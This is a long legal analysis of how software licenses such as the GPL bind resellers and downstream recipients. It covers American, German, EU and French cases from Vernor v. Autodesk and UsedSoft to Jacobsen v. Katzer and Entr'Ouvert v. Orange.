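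Copyright's general ban on distributing copies without permission stopped Vernor, because it applies to everyone. The ban has an exception for people who own their copies, but Vernor did not own his. The license mattered only because it showed what CTA had received from Autodesk, and therefore what CTA could sell. If Autodesk had sold the discs outright and CTA had merely promised not to resell them, CTA would have owed Autodesk damages for breach of contract, and Vernor would have owed nothing. The Ninth Circuit accepted this point in a footnote.

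In one respect the result is harsher than a contract would have been, because it reaches everyone further down the chain. The exception that allows the copying needed to run a program, which lawyers call the essential step defense, also covers only the "owner of a copy". A licensee does not need the exception, because the license grants permission. Vernor's customers were neither owners nor licensees, so the court held that they would infringe by installing AutoCAD. That included anyone who had paid Vernor $600 for a genuine disc and had never heard of CTA.

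Autodesk licensed only its own customer, so one improper sale left every later holder without permission to use the software. Under the GPL, later recipients keep their permission even if a distributor breaches the license.

### Courts that looked at the payment

Nine years before *Vernor*, a trial court in Los Angeles reached the opposite result on similar facts. Adobe sold bundles of its programs at a discount. One bundle of PageMaker, Acrobat, Photoshop and Illustrator cost $999, while the four programs cost $1,756 separately. SoftMan, a discount seller that had no contract with Adobe, bought bundles from distributors, split them and sold the discs one by one. Adobe's license let a customer transfer a program only with the rest of the bundle. Adobe asked for a preliminary injunction, arguing that everyone from its distributors down to the final user received only a license, and that nobody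 can pass on more rights than they have.

That is essentially the argument that later defeated Vernor. It failed in *SoftMan Products Company, LLC v. Adobe Systems Inc.*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in 2001. The court noted that distributors paid in full and carried the risk that stock would be lost, damaged or left unsold, while final customers paid once and kept the disc indefinitely. It concluded that these transactions were sales, whatever Adobe called them, so SoftMan owned its copies.

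On the separate question of contract, the court found that SoftMan had not agreed to Adobe's license, because the license appeared on screen during installation and SoftMan had never installed the software. The box carried a notice that the product was subject to a license, but the court held that reading a notice on a box is not the same as agreeing to terms during installation. It declined to follow two earlier decisions that had held resellers to restrictions that only their suppliers had accepted.

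The decision was only a preliminary ruling that Adobe was unlikely to win on copyright. It also relied on a bankruptcy case about "economic realities" that the Ninth Circuit later found unhelpful to a reseller. Trial courts in California must follow *Vernor*, so SoftMan's reasoning about ownership has lost most of its authority there. Adobe might still have struggled to meet the second part of the *Vernor* test, because its customers could resell a whole bundle. *Vernor* does not affect the ruling on assent, because it did not decide whether a reseller had accepted a license.

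European law also starts from the payment. Oracle supplied most of its database software by download, under "non-transferable" licenses with no time limit. It sold them in blocks of 25 users, so a company with 27 users had to buy two blocks. UsedSoft, a German dealer, bought unwanted licenses from Oracle's customers and resold them. UsedSoft's customers then downloaded the program from Oracle's website. Oracle won in the lower German courts, and Germany's highest civil court then referred the case for a ruling on EU law.

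In *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU treated the download and the license as a single transaction, since a copy that nobody may use is pointless. The transaction is a sale if the customer pays a fee that reflects the copy's economic value and may use the copy for an unlimited period. The court explained that otherwise a supplier could escape exhaustion merely by calling its contract a license. Under exhaustion, the copyright owner cannot oppose resale of the copy after that first sale in the EU, even if the contract forbids it.

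Later buyers in the EU may also run the program. EU law lets a "lawful acquirer" make the copies needed to run it. Oracle argued that this meant someone with a license from the copyright owner, but the Court of Justice of the EU disagreed, because the right to buy a program would be useless without the right to run it. The American provision might have been similarly broad. The commission that proposed it wanted to protect any "rightful possessor" of a copy, but Congress changed the phrase to "owner" without explaining why, and the judges in *Vernor* relied on the change.

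The court also limited resale. A customer who resells must make their own copy unusable, and cannot split a 25-user license to sell the unused part, which had been part of UsedSoft's business. The copyright owner may use product keys and other technical measures to check that the seller's copy is unusable. The court's reasoning depends on the customer having paid a fee, so it does not obviously cover software or AI model weights that people download for free.

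The American and European appeals courts therefore agreed that only a transfer of ownership ends the copyright owner's control of resale. The Ninth Circuit looked at the restrictions in the license to decide whether ownership had passed. The Court of Justice of the EU looked at what the customer had paid for and how long they could keep it, and gave the ban on transfer no weight. The European approach is easier on second-hand buyers, who can often guess that someone once paid for a program outright but have little chance of discovering what a settlement agreement from 1999 contained.

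### Restrictions that run with goods

A restriction that passes automatically to each new owner of a piece of land is a kind of servitude. For example, if the owner of a house validly imposes a rule against building above two stories, the next owner has to obey it despite never having agreed to it. Van Houweling (2008), in *The New Servitudes*, argued that software licenses meant to bind each new recipient of a program are in effect servitudes too. Courts have long been wary of servitudes on land and even warier of servitudes on movable goods.

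Van Houweling sorts the reasons for this wariness into three groups: a restriction may bind people who did not knowingly accept it or who find it hard to understand, it may outlast its purpose, and it may harm outsiders who had no say in it. The first problem is the most pressing for downstream parties. The buyer of a house makes one very large purchase and can search a public land register first, but the buyer of a second-hand disc has no such register and could easily spend more on checking the terms than on the disc. Vernor made a similar point, arguing that everyone who buys copyrighted goods might have to trace the chain of ownership back to a first sale.

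Some scholars have supported servitudes on goods. Zechariah Chafee favored them in 1928, though he was less enthusiastic when he returned to the subject in 1956. Some later writers have argued that if the law has relaxed its limits on land servitudes, it should do the same for goods. Others defend the difference. According to a review in Jotwell, Mulligan argues that information costs provide solid practical grounds for limiting servitudes on goods more strictly than those on land.

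Scholars disagree about whether the same objections apply equally to the GPL. Glen Robinson, who supports enforcing such restrictions, wrote in 2004 that the GPL does not differ from a Microsoft user license, since each is meant to create a servitude on the software. Van Houweling, then on the board of Creative Commons, which publishes standard licenses for creative works, thought this too sweeping and argued that some licenses raise the old concerns much more than others.

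The best defense of standard public licenses is that they make terms easier to learn. A programmer who has read the GPL once knows the main terms of thousands of programs and can recognize them from a short label. A company that writes its own license makes every recipient learn new terms. The GPL also takes away very little that a recipient would expect to have. Someone who has never heard of it and assumes ordinary copyright applies will use the program and perhaps resell the disc, and neither normally breaks the license. Autodesk's ban on resale, by contrast, forbids what people have always done with second-hand goods.

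This reply works only while the label stays attached and accurate. If a device maker deletes the license from its routers, the standard text saves the shop no effort, because the shop never receives it. A company that adds its own restriction to a familiar license, as Neo4j did with the Commons Clause, may even mislead a recipient who recognizes the name and doesn't read the rest.

The *Vernor* test gives different results for the two kinds of license. The GPL is written as a license, but it allows recipients to transfer copies and places almost no limits on how they use the program. A person who lawfully receives a GPL program on a disc or in a router therefore probably owns that copy, even in the Ninth Circuit. The owner of a lawful copy can resell it under the first sale rule without complying with the GPL.

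## Sellers who trusted their suppliers: the German GPL cases

A German reseller can rely on exhaustion only if the copyright owner consented to the copy's first sale in the EU. If a manufacturer ships a GPL program without its source code, the developers have not consented to the sale, so a company further down the chain may be unknowingly selling infringing goods.

Harald Welte, a Linux developer, brought three cases against German companies that blamed someone else in the supply chain. He was one of the copyright holders of netfilter/iptables, the firewall software in Linux, and founded gpl-violations.org to pursue companies that ignored the GPL.

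### Sitecom and the German website

Sitecom's German company was the subsidiary of a Dutch firm that sold network equipment. The group's website advertised a wireless router, the WL-122, and offered its firmware (the software built into a device) as a free download. The firmware contained netfilter/iptables in compiled form, including two modules that Welte had written alone. The website did not mention the GPL, and it provided neither the license text nor the source code. Welte sent a warning letter in March 2004, and Sitecom declined to sign a promise to stop. On April 1 Welte asked a Munich court for a preliminary injunction, and the court issued it the next day.

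Sitecom objected that it was a support company with no sales department, and that its Dutch parent did all the copying and distributing. The District Court of Munich I rejected this argument in its *Judgment*. The German version of the website gave only the German company's address, so the court treated the download as that company's offer. Even if the parent had made the offer, the court held, the subsidiary had supported the distribution and was at least a contributory infringer.

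The court upheld the injunction, which barred Sitecom from distributing the software unless it referred to the GPL, attached the license text and made the source code available without a license fee. Sitecom could also comply by taking the firmware down.

### Either the terms apply or there is no permission

Welte argued that Sitecom had infringed whether or not it ever agreed to the GPL. If it had agreed, section 4 of the license ended its rights when it broke the terms, and if it had not, it never had any right to copy or distribute the program. The court accepted that Sitecom infringed in either case. A defendant in this position gains little by attacking the license, because proving the GPL void would also remove its only permission to copy or distribute the program.

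When a standard term is unfair, German courts normally strike out that term and leave the rest of the contract in place. If a court had struck out only the automatic loss of rights, Sitecom might have kept its permission, and Welte would have had only a claim for breach of contract. The Munich judges acknowledged this possibility. But they also saw considerable grounds for saying that the whole license would fail if its central clauses did, since those clauses express the basic idea of open source. They did not have to decide because they found the terms valid.

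In *The GPL prevails*, Höppner (2004), then a trainee at the law firm that represented Welte, described the ruling as the first judgment anywhere on these questions.

### English terms on the internet

German law has special rules for standard terms, which one side drafts in advance for use in many contracts. A court first asks whether the terms became part of the contract, then whether they unreasonably disadvantage the other side.

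The Munich judges had no doubt that the GPL could become part of a contract with Sitecom. The netfilter website referred to the license, and anyone could read it online. The judges did not consider it an obstacle that the official text existed only in English, because English is common in the computer industry. They limited this reasoning about language to dealings between authors and a commercial software business, so a consumer who received an English license might have a better argument. In the D-Link case two years later, the Frankfurt court thought it enough that the terms were easily available on the internet.

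Neither court asked whether anyone at the company had read the license. The American court in *ProCD* relied on much more, since the program displayed its terms and would not run until the user accepted them. The German courts' lower standard is easier to defend for a business that distributes someone else's program, and so has good reason to ask where its permission comes from, than for a customer who only plugs in a router.

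The fairness of the terms was a harder question. German copyright law lets an owner limit a license to a particular kind of use, with effect against everyone, only if that use is technically and economically distinct. Distributing a program with its source code does not qualify. Both courts therefore treated the GPL as a full permission that ends if the licensee breaks the terms. They then had to consider whether this merely got around the limit, which exists partly so that goods can pass from trader to trader without hidden defects in the rights.

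The Munich judges acknowledged that if a distributor had already lost its rights when it made the copies, exhaustion does not apply, and the customer has bought from someone who was not entitled to sell. They accepted this risk because the customer can always get a license directly from the author by accepting the GPL. They thought the violator could also get a new license by accepting the terms again and complying with them. That is more lenient than the GNU Project's view that a violator of version 2 loses its rights until the copyright holders restore them.

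The GPL's direct license to each recipient helped persuade the court to enforce the GPL against a distributor. It is less useful to a shop that cannot get the source code from the manufacturer.

### D-Link, "only a distributor"

D-Link's German company, a subsidiary of a Taiwanese manufacturer, distributed hardware to businesses and consumers. In January 2006 it was selling the DSM-G600, a storage unit for home networks, without the GPL's text or the source code. The firmware contained three parts of the Linux kernel written by Werner Almesberger and David Woodhouse, who had transferred exclusive rights in them to Welte. Welte bought a unit for 141.34 euros and spent four hours examining it, partly by recording how it started up.

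D-Link promised to stop, without admitting that it had to, and offered the source code for download. Welte sued for the cost of the investigation and the warning letter, and for information about the sales. Terekhov (2006) posted an English translation of the judgment to a mailing list under the title *German-GPL victorious in Frankfurt district court*.

D-Link said at first that, as only a distributor, it did not know what code the unit contained. Welte answered with a comparison that matched strings in D-Link's code to the original programs. The court held that D-Link could not plead ignorance of firmware it was distributing, or claim that its parent company had told it nothing. The ruling was partly about evidence, since it requires a distributor that wants to dispute such a comparison to find out what is in its product and offer another explanation.

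D-Link also argued that the authors had exhausted their rights by putting the programs on the internet for everyone. The court held that exhaustion covers only the individual disc or drive that holds a downloaded copy, and never gives anyone the right to make more copies. It also did not cover the units D-Link had already sold, because the authors had not consented to sales that broke the GPL. D-Link's customers could still obtain a license by accepting the GPL themselves.

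D-Link argued that the GPL broke competition law by fixing prices and dictating the terms of later contracts. The court left this question open, because Welte would win even if D-Link was right. The whole license would then be invalid, and D-Link would have no right to use the programs.

The court treated the GPL as an offer to a group of people. Someone accepts it by doing an act that needs copyright permission, and the acceptance does not have to reach the author. On this view, D-Link had agreed to the license by distributing the programs, even if nobody there had thought about it. But the court added that without any agreement D-Link would have infringed copyright, so the result did not depend on the contract.

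The court ordered D-Link to pay 2,871.44 euros, most of it for the lawyer's warning letter. D-Link also had to disclose how many units it had bought and sold, who had supplied them, and which businesses had purchased them. Those names may be more useful than the money to a developer who wants to trace a program through a chain of companies.

### Fantec and the supplier's assurance

Fantec sold a media player, the 3DFHDL, whose firmware included iptables. It offered customers a source code package that it had received from its Chinese manufacturer. Volunteers examined the package in May 2012 at a Berlin workshop organized by the Free Software Foundation Europe. According to gpl-violations.org's *Regional court Hamburg judgement against FANTEC* (2013), the device contained iptables 1.3.7, but the package did not include the source code for it. The device's software also had a different compilation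 date from the source code in the package, which suggested that the package was out of date.

Fantec had settled an earlier complaint by Welte in 2010 and signed a promise not to violate the GPL again, with a penalty if it did. This time it said the manufacturer had assured it that the code was complete. It had also asked outside firms about checking the code and learned that such reviews were expensive and not fully reliable.

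In June 2013 the Hamburg court ruled for Welte. Jansen and Meyle explain in *The Fantec decision* that the court found Fantec negligent. A seller of firmware may not rely on its suppliers' statements about compliance. It must examine the software itself or hire experts to do so, even if that costs more. Fantec had to pay a 5,100-euro penalty and Welte's legal costs, and to disclose its distribution chain.

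The manufacturer's assurance could not have made the sales lawful, since a supplier cannot waive the developers' terms. At most, it could have shown that Fantec was not at fault, and German law normally requires fault before a company owes a contractual penalty. Fantec's earlier violation made this hard to argue. The argument about cost was not very strong either, since volunteers had found the gap by comparing the programs on the device with the package.

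The court did not decide whether source code from an older version would have been enough. Under the ruling, a distributor must check for missing programs, but it has little guidance on how closely the source code must match the firmware.

### What importers and retailers should expect

German courts, like American ones, can order someone to stop infringing even if that person is not at fault, but fault matters for damages. In *Fantec*, the court considered fault in deciding on a penalty that the company had agreed to pay, not in measuring copyright damages. Another court might well expect the same checks from a company that had made no such promise, but the ruling does not establish that.

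None of the defendants was an ordinary shop either. Sitecom and D-Link were subsidiaries that could ask their parent companies about the software, and Fantec sold a player under its own name. A retail chain with thousands of products cannot inspect the firmware in each one, and a judge might consider this when deciding whether the chain was negligent. The chain would still have to stop selling a non-compliant device if the developer obtained an injunction.

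An importer can best protect itself before it places the order, when the manufacturer still wants its business. It can insist on receiving the complete source code, have an engineer compare it with the firmware, and refuse delivery if the source for any program is missing. Jansen and Meyle recommend written standards for suppliers and a process for approving and auditing their code. An importer can also make the manufacturer promise to cover its losses. This promise may get the importer its money back, but it is no defense against the developer, who is not a party to it.

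### The BusyBox suits in New York

American developers also sued companies at the consumer end of the supply chain. BusyBox is a set of small utility programs included in many electronic devices. On December 14, 2009, the Software Freedom Law Center's *Best Buy, Samsung, Westinghouse, And Eleven Other Brands Named In SFLC Lawsuit* (2009) announced a copyright suit against 14 companies over televisions, DVD players and other products. The law firm represented the BusyBox developer Erik Andersen and the Software Freedom Conservancy, the project's non-profit home.

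One defendant, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, told the court that it would not litigate because it had sold all its assets, Courthouse News reported, although it later bought back what it needed to reopen its business. The developers asked for a default judgment. The Conservancy's president explained in *More GPL Enforcement Progress* (2010) that this meant winning because "Westinghouse stopped showing up."

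Judge Shira Scheindlin granted the request in July 2010. Westinghouse had kept distributing BusyBox after the developers notified it, which she called willful infringement. She awarded $30,000 in statutory damages and tripled it to $90,000, according to Out-Law News. *BusyBox and the GPL Prevail Again (Groklaw)* adds that Westinghouse also owed $47,865 in legal fees and costs. She ordered the company to stop distributing the software and to hand over the infringing televisions, which the developers planned to give to charity. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Conservancy Receives Default Judgment For BusyBox GPL Enforcement* (2010) called the order the first American injunction to permanently stop a company from distributing GPL software in violation of the license.

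The judgment is a weak precedent because the defendant defaulted. In a default, an American court generally accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations about liability as true. Nobody argued that a device supplier was to blame, that first sale protected the televisions, or that the GPL was invalid. The developers had also asked for summary judgment, which would have required the judge to consider whether they deserved to win on the undisputed facts. The court said in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. v. Best Buy Co., Inc. et al* (2010) that it did not need to address that request once it had granted the default.

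The claims against the other companies ended at different times, those against Samsung in May 2010 and those against Best Buy in June 2011. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Copyleft Compliance Projects* describes these as settlements and says the charity generally settles only when it believes that the company complies fully or is about to. If so, the suits probably got source code to customers. But a company may settle because its lawyers expect to lose, because publishing the code is cheaper than a trial, or because it wants to stay on good terms with programmers. A settlement does not show which reason applied, and it binds only those who sign it.

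The Munich and Frankfurt rulings carry more weight because the defendants raised objections and the judges answered them. Both rulings are still trial court decisions, which other German courts do not have to follow, but the Frankfurt judges cited the Munich ruling when explaining that a later purchaser can get a license from the author.

### Steck v. AVM

Developers had brought or helped bring all of these cases, but Sebastian Steck was a customer. In May 2021 he asked the Berlin company AVM for the source code of libraries in his home router, a Fritz!Box 4020. Libraries are collections of code that other programs use, and these were under version 2.1 of the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The LGPL resembles the GPL but lets companies keep their own programs closed if they only link them to the library. Steck had written a logging function for one library to see which programs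 in the router were contacting internet servers and what data they sent.

AVM sent him a download link, but the code would not compile and he could not install his version on the router. Under the LGPL, complete source code includes "the scripts used to control compilation and installation of the library." After two years of complaints and lawyers' letters, he sued in Berlin in July 2023 with funding from the Conservancy.

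Steck did not own the copyright, so he needed a contract claim. His lawyers argued in their complaint (JBB Rechtsanwälte, *Klage*, 2023) that AVM had made a license agreement with the developers of the libraries, and that everyone who receives a compiled library is a third-party beneficiary of that agreement under section 328 of the German Civil Code. They also relied on AVM's written offer of source code. The Conservancy has made a similar claim against the television maker Vizio in California.

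The practical dispute was narrower than the legal one. To compile the code, Steck needed the value of one undocumented setting, which turned out to be "drgfly". He also wanted to install his modified library permanently, but AVM had told him only how to load it into the router's temporary memory, which was erased whenever the router restarted. AVM supplied the missing setting during the case, and in April 2024 it gave him instructions for installing his version permanently.

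Once the code worked, the two sides agreed that only the costs were left to decide. In its *Decision* (2024), the Berlin II Regional Court ordered AVM to pay them, and the only reason it gave was that AVM had agreed to do so. The court did not mention the LGPL or third-party rights in the order.

Both sides described this as a victory. The Software Freedom Conservancy wrote in *SFC-funded lawsuit gets software repair and reinstall for users of AVM routers* (2025) that there was "now no doubt" that both licenses entitle owners to install lasting changes. AVM replied in heise online's *Confusion after lawsuit against AVM over Fritzbox firmware* that its source code had always been sufficient and that Steck's error messages pointed to inexperience. The Conservancy's claim goes too far, because no judge ruled on what the license requires. But AVM's account does not explain why Steck could install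 the libraries only after AVM sent him more information. Steck's *Quelltext-Klage als Verbraucher* (2025) gives the most accurate summary, that there was no judgment and no precedent.

AVM gave the information to one customer and did not add the scripts to its public download page, so the Conservancy published them. The scripts covered only the LGPL libraries, and the Conservancy says AVM has still not supplied the installation scripts for the GPL parts of the firmware, such as Linux.

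Steck has since proposed a way to cover more than one router. German law allows registered consumer associations to sue businesses that break consumer protection rules, including those on defective digital products. An association with at least 75 members could argue that incomplete source code is a defect and seek an order covering all of a manufacturer's current and future models.

### Penalties as a source of income

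The German procedure can also reward people who care more about money than source code. A warning letter normally asks the company to sign a promise to stop violating the license, with a penalty for any later breach. Once it has signed, the company can owe the penalty for another infringing product even if the developer has lost nothing. Fantec paid a penalty of 5,100 euros, but a developer who collects such promises from many companies could make far more.

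Patrick McHardy, a former head of the netfilter core team, became the best-known subject of this criticism. In 2017 he bought a satellite television receiver from Geniatech Europe, the German representative of a manufacturer in Shenzhen, and found that it came with neither the source code nor an offer to provide it. A Cologne court issued an injunction that covered every version of Linux and barred Geniatech from linking to Linux on its website unless it complied with the GPL. Geniatech admitted past mistakes but appealed, arguing that the order was too broad.

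Welte attended the appeal hearing in March 2018 and described it in *Report from the Geniatech vs. McHardy GPL violation court hearing* (2018). Geniatech alleged that McHardy had pursued at least 38 cases, demanded 1.8 million euros in one of them, and collected more than 2 million in total. The court did not test these figures, but it indicated that it leaned toward Geniatech, because McHardy could enforce rights only in code that he had written or adapted, not in the whole kernel, and had not shown clearly enough which code that was. More than 15,000 people had worked on Linux, and a title such as "maintainer" did not prove authorship. McHardy withdrew the request for the injunction and had to pay the costs, so the court never issued a written ruling on these points.

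Other enforcers had already distanced themselves from McHardy. In 2015 the Conservancy and the Free Software Foundation published principles for community enforcement, which put compliance ahead of money and treat lawsuits as a last resort. *The Importance of Following Community-Oriented Principles in GPL Enforcement Work* (Kühn and Sandler, 2016) criticized McHardy for refusing to endorse these principles or explain his refusal. It acknowledged that few facts about his cases were public and that many rumors were circulating. It also reported that the Conservancy had received no money from GPL enforcement since its 2012 fiscal year. This is evidence that the Conservancy's motive is not profit, but also that this kind of enforcement depends on donations.

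The principles are voluntary. Version 3 of the GPL offers firmer protection by giving violators a cure period, or time to fix the violation, but the Linux kernel is under version 2. In 2017 a group of kernel developers therefore signed a statement extending version 3's cure periods to their own contributions. The statement does not bind developers who did not sign it, and it might not help a company that owes a penalty under a separate promise.

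Three netfilter developers, including Welte, sued McHardy in 2020. The District Court of Mannheim's *Court Order* (2022) records the settlement the parties reached in December 2021. All four agreed not to enforce their rights in the Linux kernel or the netfilter programs unless a majority of the project's active core team consents. The agreement also covers penalties under promises that companies had already signed, but it does not affect two proceedings then pending in Hamburg.

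A company that receives a demand from one of the four can use the missing consent as a defense, even though it did not sign the settlement and may never have seen it. The company still has to comply with the GPL, and any other kernel developer can sue over their own code.

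## Infringement or breach of contract: Jacobsen v. Katzer and Entr'Ouvert v. Orange

Harald Welte could sue Sitecom and D-Link for copyright infringement without proving that either had agreed to the GPL, because infringement, unlike breach of contract, does not require an agreement. A company that has violated a license therefore has good reason to argue that it breached a contract at most.

If the company clearly accepted the license, the argument is mostly about remedies. Copyright law usually offers the owner better remedies, because damages for breach of contract generally cover only the actual loss, which may be close to nothing if the owner gave the program away.

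When someone never saw the license, the owner's right to sue them can depend on whether a court reads a clause as a condition or a covenant. Suppose a license allows everyone to copy and distribute a program, and a court reads its source code clause as a covenant. A website operator who never saw the license still has permission to distribute the program but never promised to supply the source, so the owner cannot sue for infringement or breach of contract. If the clause is a condition, the operator infringes unless they supply the source.

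### Model trains and "provided that"

Robert Jacobsen, a physics professor and model train hobbyist, managed an open-source project called JMRI (Java Model Railroad Interface). Its DecoderPro software lets hobbyists use a computer to program the chips that control model trains. Anyone could download it free of charge under the Artistic License.

Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, Decoder Commander, which included parts of JMRI's decoder definition files. The company's version left out the authors' names, JMRI's copyright notices and the reference to the license. The company also did not state that the files came from JMRI or describe how it had changed them, so Katzer's customers could not learn from those files that the code came with license terms.

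Jacobsen sued for infringement and asked for a preliminary injunction, which the trial court refused in August 2007. The court called the license "intentionally broad" because it let any member of the public modify and distribute the files, even commercially. In the court's view, the duty to credit JMRI did not limit this permission, so Katzer might have broken a contract but had not infringed copyright. This also decided the injunction, because courts in the western states then presumed irreparable harm from a likely infringement but not from a breach of contract.

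In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit set aside the trial court's decision and held that the license terms were conditions. The appeal went to the Federal Circuit, which hears patent cases, because Jacobsen had also challenged one of Katzer's patents. The court applied the Ninth Circuit's copyright law, but its reading of that law does not bind the Ninth Circuit.

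The court relied first on the wording. The Artistic License says it will "state the conditions" for copying. It allows people to modify and distribute the files "provided that" they mark their changes and do at least one of four other things, such as making the changes freely available or renaming the modified programs and documenting the differences. Under California contract law, "provided that" usually introduces a condition. The court cited a 1911 case about a lease that would end when the landlord sold the property, provided that the landlord paid compensation.

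Katzer argued that Jacobsen had no economic rights to protect because he gave the code away. The court answered that an owner may ask for compliance instead of money, and that this choice "is entitled to no less legal recognition." Crediting the project sends users to its website, where some may join in, and a record of changes helps the project learn from other people's work. The judges also doubted that the terms would mean much without injunctions. Both sides had admitted at the hearing that there might be no way to calculate damages for breach of contract.

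The court did not have to find that Katzer had agreed to anything. It pointed out that under the license, anyone who does not accept the conditions must "make other arrangements" with the copyright holder, and Katzer had made none. The Munich court had used much the same reasoning against Sitecom.

Lawrence Lessig, a law professor and co-founder of Creative Commons, welcomed the ruling. He described open licenses as copyright licenses that "expire if you fail to abide by the terms". That fairly describes a license made up only of conditions, but many licenses also contain promises.

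### What Jacobsen won

After the ruling, the case returned to Judge Jeffrey White, who again refused Jacobsen a preliminary injunction in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2009), a January 5 order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The Supreme Court had meanwhile tightened the rules, requiring plaintiffs to show that irreparable harm was likely and not just possible. Jacobsen had described delays and wasted effort in developing the software, but White found no evidence of them. Katzer also said he had stopped using the files.

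In the same order, White dismissed Jacobsen's contract claim. Jacobsen had not said what loss the breach caused, and White also held that copyright law preempted the claim as drafted, because it concerned only copying, adapting and distributing the files. In 2007 White had held that Jacobsen's only claim was for breach of contract. If the 2007 ruling had stood, Jacobsen might have ended up with no claim over the files under copyright or contract law, although White allowed him to rewrite the contract claim.

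On December 10 the same court ruled that Katzer had infringed Jacobsen's copyright (*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, 2009). Katzer had argued that the files were only data, but White found that the volunteers had selected and arranged the data creatively enough for copyright to protect the files. He left the amount of damages for trial but rejected the argument that there could be no damages because the program was free, since an expert had put a value on the volunteers' work. Jacobsen conceded that he could not claim statutory damages or legal fees. He had registered the copyright only in June 2006, and Katzer said that the infringement had happened before then.

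The December order also dealt with a limit that nobody had communicated. In 2006 Katzer had bought the rights to a chip maker's reference manual, and he later claimed $6 million from Jacobsen because JMRI's files included data from it. The chip maker had given JMRI's programmers oral permission. Katzer's side conceded there was no evidence that anyone had told the programmers about a limit on that permission, but argued that it must have had one. White found no support for this in the facts or in persuasive legal authority. Someone with the owner's permission is thus in a much better position to plead ignorance than someone without it.

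The parties settled in February 2010. According to JMRI's *Settlement Agreement* (2010), Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 over 18 months and accepted a permanent injunction against further misuse of the project's software. The project had spent significantly more than $100,000 on the dispute. The judge signed the *Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2010) on February 22. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer Settled*, Meeker (2010) noted that an injunction won in court would have carried more weight as precedent, and considered the 2008 appeal ruling the real victory.

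### A limit from World of Warcraft

If the words "provided that" always created a condition, a licensor could turn any rule into one. For example, a software company could let people run its program provided that they never criticized the company, then sue its critics for infringement.

The Ninth Circuit ruled this out in *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010). MDY sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early levels of Blizzard's online game World of Warcraft. Blizzard's terms of use, which every player had to accept, banned such programs.

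Running the game copies it into the computer's memory. Blizzard argued that players who used Glider had no permission to make this copy, and that MDY was liable for helping them. A program's owner has a right to make such a copy, but the court held that the players were only licensees under the test it had set three months earlier in *Vernor*.

The court nevertheless held that the ban on Glider was a covenant. Nothing in that part of the terms made permission to play depend on obeying the ban, and the heading "Limitations on Your Use of the Service" did not change this. Under Delaware law, which governed the terms, courts read an unclear clause as a covenant where possible because someone who breaks a condition can lose all their rights.

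Blizzard's claim would have failed even with better drafting. The court held that a breach is an infringement only if the licensee exceeds the license by doing something that copyright reserves to the owner, such as copying, adapting or distributing the work. It used an example from an earlier case, in which a license allows someone to make one copy of a book but not to read the last ten pages. A licensee who makes a hundred copies infringes, but one who makes a single copy and reads to the end only breaches the contract, because copyright does not restrict reading.

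Blizzard's terms contained both types of rule. A player who created an adaptation of the game without consent would infringe copyright, but one who harassed other players with messages would not. Glider neither copied nor altered the game. The court refused to base infringement on the copy in the computer's memory, because a software company could then treat "any disfavored conduct during software use" as infringement.

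Courts in the western states therefore ask whether the permission depends on the license term and whether the term has a "nexus", or connection, to one of the owner's exclusive rights. The court did not explain how close this connection has to be. It also suggested that someone who keeps using a program without paying for it may infringe, even though paying is not an act of copying, because, it said, payment has a distinct connection to every commercial copyright license. This exception is sensible, but it makes it harder to predict which breaches count as infringement.

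MDY was still liable under a federal law against tools for getting around access controls, because it had redesigned Glider to avoid Blizzard's detection software. The court also ordered a trial on whether MDY had wrongfully interfered with Blizzard's contracts with its players. Such a claim can succeed against someone who made no promise, but ordinarily only if they knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it, so it is of little use against a person who has never heard of the terms.

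### A photo editor with two rules

Suppose a developer releases a photo editor under a license with two rules. People may distribute copies provided that they include the source code, and they may use the editor provided that they do not forge identity documents with it. Ana downloads the editor from a website that has deleted the license.

If Ana sells copies without the source code, she infringes, even though she has never seen the license.

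If she uses the program to forge a passport, she commits a crime, but under *MDY* she probably does not infringe the developer's copyright. The computer makes the same temporary copy of the program whether she is editing a passport or a holiday photo. The developer also cannot sue her for breach of contract, because she never agreed to the license. Both rules use the words "provided that", but only the rule about distribution binds her.

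### A login library for the French state

French courts spent years on a different question. They asked whether an owner whose licensee breaks a license may sue for infringement at all.

Entr'Ouvert is a software cooperative owned by its 19 employees. It wrote Lasso, a library that lets people log in once and use several online services. Companies can use Lasso free of charge under version 2 of the GPL, or pay for a commercial license if their plans are incompatible with the GPL.

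In late 2005 the French government invited bids for Mon service public, a website where people could deal with several public services through one account. The telecom company Orange won the contract for the part that managed users' identities. Its system, IDMP, contained a modified version of Lasso. Orange supplied the system under its own terms and without Lasso's source code. The website ran from 2009 to 2016.

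Orange was well aware of the license. Entr'Ouvert had sent it several price offers, and one from January 2005 recorded that an Orange subsidiary needed a license for a proprietary system incompatible with the GPL. Entr'Ouvert did not sue the state, which was the party further down the chain. The GPL does not restrict running a program, and the state received its license to Lasso directly from Entr'Ouvert.

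Entr'Ouvert had evidence seized at Orange's head office in April 2011 and sued a few days later. In June 2019, after an expert investigation of more than four years, the Paris trial court ruled that Entr'Ouvert could not sue for infringement. Under the French rule of non-cumul, a party to a contract cannot sue the other party in tort for breaching it. Infringement counts as a tort, so the court held that Entr'Ouvert should have sued for breach of contract.

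This rule applies only between parties to a contract. Oddly, a company that had accepted the GPL and broken it could therefore escape an infringement claim, but a downstream company that had never accepted the license, or even heard of it, could not.

### The Cour de cassation changes the route

In December 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the same problem in another French case, between IT Development and Free Mobile. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU* explains that the Paris appeal court had asked whether breaking a software license is an infringement or a matter for contract law. The EU court answered that breaking a clause about the owner's intellectual property rights is an infringement under the EU directive on enforcing those rights, so the owner must receive the directive's protections.

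But according to the law firm Wiggin, the EU court left each country to decide whether the owner's claim is in contract or tort, as long as the owner gets those protections. The Paris appeal court took this as permission to keep the French rule, and in March 2021 it again refused to let Entr'Ouvert sue for infringement. It did award Entr'Ouvert €150,000 for parasitism, a French tort that covers profiting from another business's work and investment without paying for it.

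The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, overturned the refusal in *Pourvoi n° 21-15.386* (2022). Contract damages in France generally cannot exceed what the parties could foresee or had agreed on, and a contract claimant cannot have the disputed goods seized. The directive requires courts to be able to order such seizures and to consider the infringer's profits when they set damages. Because a contract claim did not provide these protections, the court held that the owner may sue for infringement.

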